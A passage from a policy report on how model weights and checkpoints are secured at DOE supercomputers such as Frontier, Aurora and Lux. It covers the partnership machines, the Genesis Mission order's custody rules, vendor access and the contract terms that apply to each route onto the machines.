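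A facility that found a theft might not announce it. The owner of an unimportant model might prefer to forget about it, and investigators might ask for silence. Private companies are also tempted to keep thefts quiet, and they have the added worry of losing customers or investors. A count of known thefts therefore cannot show whether the facilities or private clusters are safer.

### Should open science meet a company's standard?

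Scientists who use Frontier and Aurora can fairly object to a comparison with Anthropic. They plan to publish their work, and many of their models would do no harm if they leaked. Requiring a second approver for every file would slow down a student who needs to restart a failed run overnight. Security also requires staff. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, and the same share of a 20-person research group would be about one full-time security officer.

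A leaked university model may also add little to what anyone can already download. The largest INCITE award on Aurora supplies roughly a hundredth of the computing that the 2025 export rule set as its threshold for controlling weights. A general-purpose language model trained with that much computing would probably be weaker than the best free models. The blogger at rud.is considers GLM 5.3, a free model, as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to invited users. That opinion is generous to the free model, but if it were even roughly right, a thief would gain little from a university's copy.

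These are good arguments against guarding every checkpoint as closely as Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not do that either. As of February 2026, it did not require ASL-3 protections for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller commercial models, because the model was less capable. By that standard, an unreleased weather model would need only ordinary protection, as would most other unreleased models on Orion and Flare.

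The objection is weaker for a specialised biology model. Such a model could be dangerous with far less training than a large language model needs, and freely downloadable language models may not have the same ability. Even if its makers intend to publish it, they may change their minds after testing it, and by then someone else may already have a copy.

DOE's facilities already treat some projects differently. OLCF keeps health records and data covered by arms-export rules in a separate directory, and this isn't seen as a threat to unrelated research such as astronomy. That separation depends on the kind of data a project uses, whereas Anthropic decides how to protect a model based on what the finished model can do. The published application process doesn't require a test of model capabilities on Frontier or Aurora, so a facility that wanted to protect a few hazardous models would first have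 to identify them.

Some controls would also be much harder to adopt than others. Two-person approval would be a burden on a team of four, and physically isolated networks are hard even for Anthropic, which was sceptical in May 2026 that they would be feasible within one to two years. Logging who opened each file would take researchers almost no effort, although it might slow the disks on a system with billions of files. Closing new directories by default to everyone outside the project would be easier still.

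## What changes when companies share the government's newer machines?

In October 2025 DOE announced the first of a new group of supercomputers that companies help pay for in return for part of the computing time. Of the three announced so far, only Lux, at Oak Ridge, appears to have opened to users by late November 2026. Outside researchers do not seem to get time on it through INCITE or ALCC. Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission, DOE's national programme for using AI in science, and the other half goes to paying customers, including AMD, which supplied the chips. A company's secret checkpoints can therefore be stored on the same file system as a university's open research. Fewer of the terms are public than for Frontier and Aurora.

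### The partnership model

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes a new model in which DOE and private partners both invest in a machine and share its computing power. DOE expects this to cut setup time from years to months. DOE is still buying Discovery, which will far outperform Frontier, through a traditional competitive procurement, for delivery in 2028.

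DOE put the total public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion but did not say how much each side would pay. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reported that the companies would pay for the hardware and software and the laboratory would host the machines. That seems to conflict with DOE's description of investment from both sides. The one known contribution is from HPE, which built Lux and put in $37 million in kind, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*.

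### Lux at Oak Ridge

Lux has more than 500 nodes and more than 4,000 AMD GPUs. It opened in mid-November 2026, several months later than planned, and entered the world supercomputer ranking at number 14. It ran the ranking's benchmark at about a sixth of Frontier's speed, but the benchmark uses high-precision arithmetic, and AMD designed Lux's chips mainly for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI.

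OLCF operates Lux for DOE and gives half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year to Genesis projects, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The other half is for proprietary use at the rate DOE charges at its user facilities. AMD will use some of that half for development and testing and offer some to new partners. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* reports that this half will be available to AMD, so AMD may control all of it.

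A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, enough to keep about 40 nodes running continuously. The paid half could serve five such customers year-round, or fewer once AMD takes its share. Projects can start in any month and run for six months to five years.

This division leaves no time for INCITE or ALCC. In its terms for Lux, OLCF doesn't mention either program or the small trial grants that most newcomers use to start on Frontier.

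### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

Argonne's two partnership machines are much larger, at least on paper. Argonne National Laboratory announced them with NVIDIA and Oracle in October 2025, in *Argonne Expands Nation’s AI Infrastructure With Powerful New Supercomputers and Public-Private Partnerships*. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that Equinox was to come first, in the first half of 2026. Both machines were still on the department's timeline in *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, a March presentation by Finkel (2026), the acting head of the DOE programme that oversees both facilities.

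| | Lux | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne |
| GPUs | More than 4,000 AMD | 10,000 NVIDIA | 100,000 NVIDIA |
| Company partners | AMD, HPE | NVIDIA, Oracle | NVIDIA, Oracle |
| Status, late November 2026 | Open | Due in 2026; no opening announced, it seems | Planned |
| Owner of the hardware | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Division of time | Half Genesis, half paid | Not stated | Not stated |
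| Way in for outsiders | Genesis project or purchase | Not stated | Not stated |

Solstice may still need most of its money. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center" (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Like Solstice, the centre would have 100,000 GPUs supplied by NVIDIA, so it is probably Solstice under another name or a new version of the plan. Argonne expects private investors to put at least $6 billion into the first phase over 18 months. It also asked who would want to use, co-fund or reserve capacity.

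Companies that reserve capacity will want to know whether they can keep their results secret. Aurora users sign a form stating that their access is non-proprietary, so Argonne would probably need a new kind of contract for these companies. Argonne described Equinox and Solstice as machines for training frontier models "for open science", but DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* reports that Solstice's partnership will include industry "use cases" as well as money.

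Oracle also agreed to give DOE researchers immediate access to its AI computing, before either machine existed. If that computing runs in Oracle's own data centres, the company stores government scientists' checkpoints, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Argonne did not say where the computers are or who can read what researchers store on them.

### How much larger a model could get

Even the smallest purchase on Lux could train the 70-billion-parameter example model from earlier sections. Each node has eight GPUs, each capable of up to 5 petaflops in the 8-bit arithmetic that AMD quotes for training. Real training runs fall well short of that peak, so the estimate below assumes a third of it. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data.

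- Computing bought: 175,000 node-hours × 3,600 seconds × 40 petaflops ÷ 3 ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations.
- Computing needed: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

On 400 nodes, Oak Ridge's example of how to spend the minimum, the run would take just under two weeks. If a customer could buy the entire paid half for a year, it would get about 8 × 10^25 operations, not far below the 10^26 threshold for model weights in the abandoned 2025 export rule. Solstice could pass that threshold in about a week if one job had the whole machine and its GPUs were only as fast as Lux's.

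TechRadar notes that Frontier has already been used to train models with a trillion parameters. But a team that can fit a model of that size on Frontier may not have enough computing hours to finish training it, and a checkpoint isn't valuable until training is finished. A stolen general-purpose model from Frontier or Aurora would probably add little to what anyone can already download, but this is less true of Lux and would hardly be true of Solstice.

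Larger models also fill storage faster. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 TB, so the standard 50 TB project area on Orion would hold four. Teams that need more space will have to ask OLCF for it or move copies elsewhere sooner.

### Company secrets and open science on one file system

Lux projects store their files on Orion, the file system that Frontier uses. OLCF already allows some proprietary work on Frontier, so company weights on Orion would not be new. On Lux, though, the weights belong to the customers who get half of the machine's time.

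Lux and Frontier both run under DOE Moderate, a set of security controls that permits export-controlled software and data. OLCF plans to add a stricter level that would also allow medical records and data covered by the arms-export rules. That level could also help open science if university teams with hazardous models could request it. OLCF has not said who will be able to use it or what it will add.

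AMD's position is the most unusual part of the arrangement because it supplied the chips and much of the software, helped pay for the machine, uses it, and recruits other users. OLCF gives root privileges on its systems to authorised vendor staff but does not name the vendors. If AMD's engineers have such privileges on Lux, they could read the checkpoints of other customers, including some who might be deciding whether to buy chips from AMD or a competitor. AMD may have signed strict terms about this, but customers cannot check them in any published policy.

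Lux also changes how long weights stay exposed. On Frontier, a job loads a model, runs and ends. Channel Post MEA's *HPE to Build Next-generation Supercomputer “Discovery” and AI cluster “Lux”*, a copy of HPE's announcement, describes Lux as a cloud-like platform for many separate customers, and OLCF expects to set some nodes aside for services that run continuously. A model run as such a service keeps its weights in memory the whole time, on a machine that accepts requests over a network. One Lux node has 2.3 TB of GPU memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter.

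OLCF also invites teams with time on both machines to generate data on Frontier, save it to Orion and train on it with Lux. Suppose a drug company simulates molecules on a free Frontier grant, then pays to train a private model on Lux, largely on the results. If Oak Ridge's agreement gives the government the same rights in data as Argonne's does, DOE could share the simulations with anyone, including a rival that wanted to train its own model, even if the company kept its checkpoint secret.

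The rules on screening foreign users are also harder to apply here. DOE waives its enhanced review of people from countries of risk when they do research under a user agreement. It is unclear whether this waiver would cover AMD's staff and the partners it brings in if their access rests on AMD's contract with DOE. A Chinese engineer at AMD might need an under secretary's approval for work that a Chinese student on a university project could do without it.

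### What the Genesis order requires

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). He told the energy secretary to build a platform that joins DOE's supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and AI models for particular sciences. The platform must meet federal cybersecurity, classification and supply-chain requirements.

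Most of the rules that bear on custody are in section 5(c), on working with companies and universities. The secretary must:

- write standard partnership agreements, including agreements for sharing data and models;
- set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, and on trade secrets;
- apply "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity to outside collaborators who use datasets, models or computers, and make them comply with export controls and privacy law;
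- set procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users and collaborators.

The rules on outside collaborators go further than anything in the INCITE instructions. They explicitly cover access to models, while Argonne's user agreement covers weights only through a general clause about data. If DOE took the vetting requirement literally, it would have to check American users as well as foreign nationals, though Americans need no approval under its foreign-access order.

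But the order only instructs officials. It sets deadlines for the computing inventory, the datasets and a first demonstration, but none for the agreements or the vetting procedures in section 5(c). Its last section rules out any right that outsiders could enforce against the government. So a company whose weights leaked from a Genesis project could not sue DOE for failing to write the cybersecurity rules, and would have to rely on its own contract.

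The order also does not specify who holds the checkpoints a project produces. The secretary's ownership policies or the individual agreements could settle that.

### What DOE has put in place

DOE has made more visible progress on projects and partners than on the rules. The secretary had until 24 March 2026 to plan how to bring in outside datasets, with suitable cybersecurity measures. In February Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, said that teams were already testing their own systems by using AI to attack and defend them, and were also considering counterintelligence, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Such tests help more against outside attackers than against a project member who copies a file.

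By November DOE had unveiled the platform and chosen project teams, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Three of the projects on Lux deal with fusion plants, river forecasting, and custom AI models for materials such as 3D-printed alloys. The materials project will presumably leave many checkpoints, since its purpose is to produce models.

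A consortium supports the partnerships. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* reports that TechWerx, which runs it, will help members find partners and complete agreements. Membership grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 in November. DOE could easily spread standard agreements through the consortium, but it does not appear to have published the model-sharing agreement that the order calls for, or a vetting procedure specific to Genesis. It may have written both for internal use.

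MeriTalk reports that project teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets rights to use them. These terms resemble those of the ordinary non-proprietary agreement. Both leave the ownership of model weights unclear, because a file of weights is not obviously an invention.

It is also undecided who may take part. Gil speaks of making the mission's computing available to scientists across the country and to "our collaborators around the world". In January, eleven senators cited the Genesis Mission when they asked for tighter limits on foreign access. The question is more pressing because the mission's list of national challenges now includes using AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. DOE will presumably do that work on classified systems, which outside users of Lux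 cannot access.

The secretary's first annual report on the mission was due to the president by 24 November 2026. It must describe user engagement and partnerships, but the order does not require anyone to publish it. The mission's 2027 funding is also uncertain. As of late November, Congress had not yet passed it, and both chambers had rejected a $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office.

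### Company models on laboratory systems

Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the partners in DOE's Genesis Mission. Industry has pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other help. Where tokens mean prepaid use of a model on the company's own computers, the company keeps the weights, and the laboratory's researchers have to trust it with their questions and data.

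Some companies go further and put the model itself on a government machine. In January 2025, before the Genesis Mission existed, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In such an arrangement, the company still owns the model, but the contractor that runs the laboratory holds a working copy. The contractor's administrators could probably read the weights from disk or memory unless the hardware keeps them encrypted while the model runs.

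A list of partners does not show which of these arrangements each company has accepted. For a hosted model, the agreement would need to cover who has root access, whether anyone logs it, and when the laboratory must delete its copy. Anthropic's published requirements for partners that run its models include approval before access and logs of what each user did. ALCF warns that it has no audit trail, at least for its administrators, so Aurora's ordinary project storage would not meet that standard. A laboratory would probably have to put a hosted model on a separate system.

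Fine-tuning makes ownership harder to settle. If a laboratory trains a company's model further on unpublished government data, the new checkpoint may have memorised parts of that data, so the company could not safely take it away. The checkpoint also contains the company's weights, so DOE could not publish it without giving away the original model. The standard agreement on model sharing would be the natural place to decide who keeps the checkpoint and who destroys it.

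### Contracts in place of a published agreement

Someone planning to train a model at Oak Ridge now has three main routes, and fewer terms are public for any route that leads to Lux.

| | Frontier through INCITE | Lux through Genesis | Lux by purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Scientific panels and an awards committee | DOE chooses projects; how it divides time on Lux is not public | OLCF handles applications; AMD offers some of its time |
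| Size | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Not public | At least 175,000 node-hours per six months |
| Length | One to three years | Not public | Six months to five years |
| Results | Users promise to try to publish | Teams typically own inventions; nothing specific on weights | Private |
| Contract | Published templates, some of them old | Not public | An older proprietary template is public; AMD's contract and the price are not |

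A company paying for Lux can bargain for encryption, a ban on vendor access or a record of who opened its files. The standard INCITE terms give a university none of these, so private contracts are not always worse for custody. DOE also has good reasons to keep some details from attackers, and suppliers normally keep their prices secret.

The disadvantage falls mainly on other people. A university team on Orion can read in OLCF's policy that administrators may open its files, but it cannot find out what OLCF has promised AMD about the same storage. DOE could publish the clauses on access, logging and deletion in its partner agreements without revealing prices. It already publishes its templates for ordinary and proprietary users.
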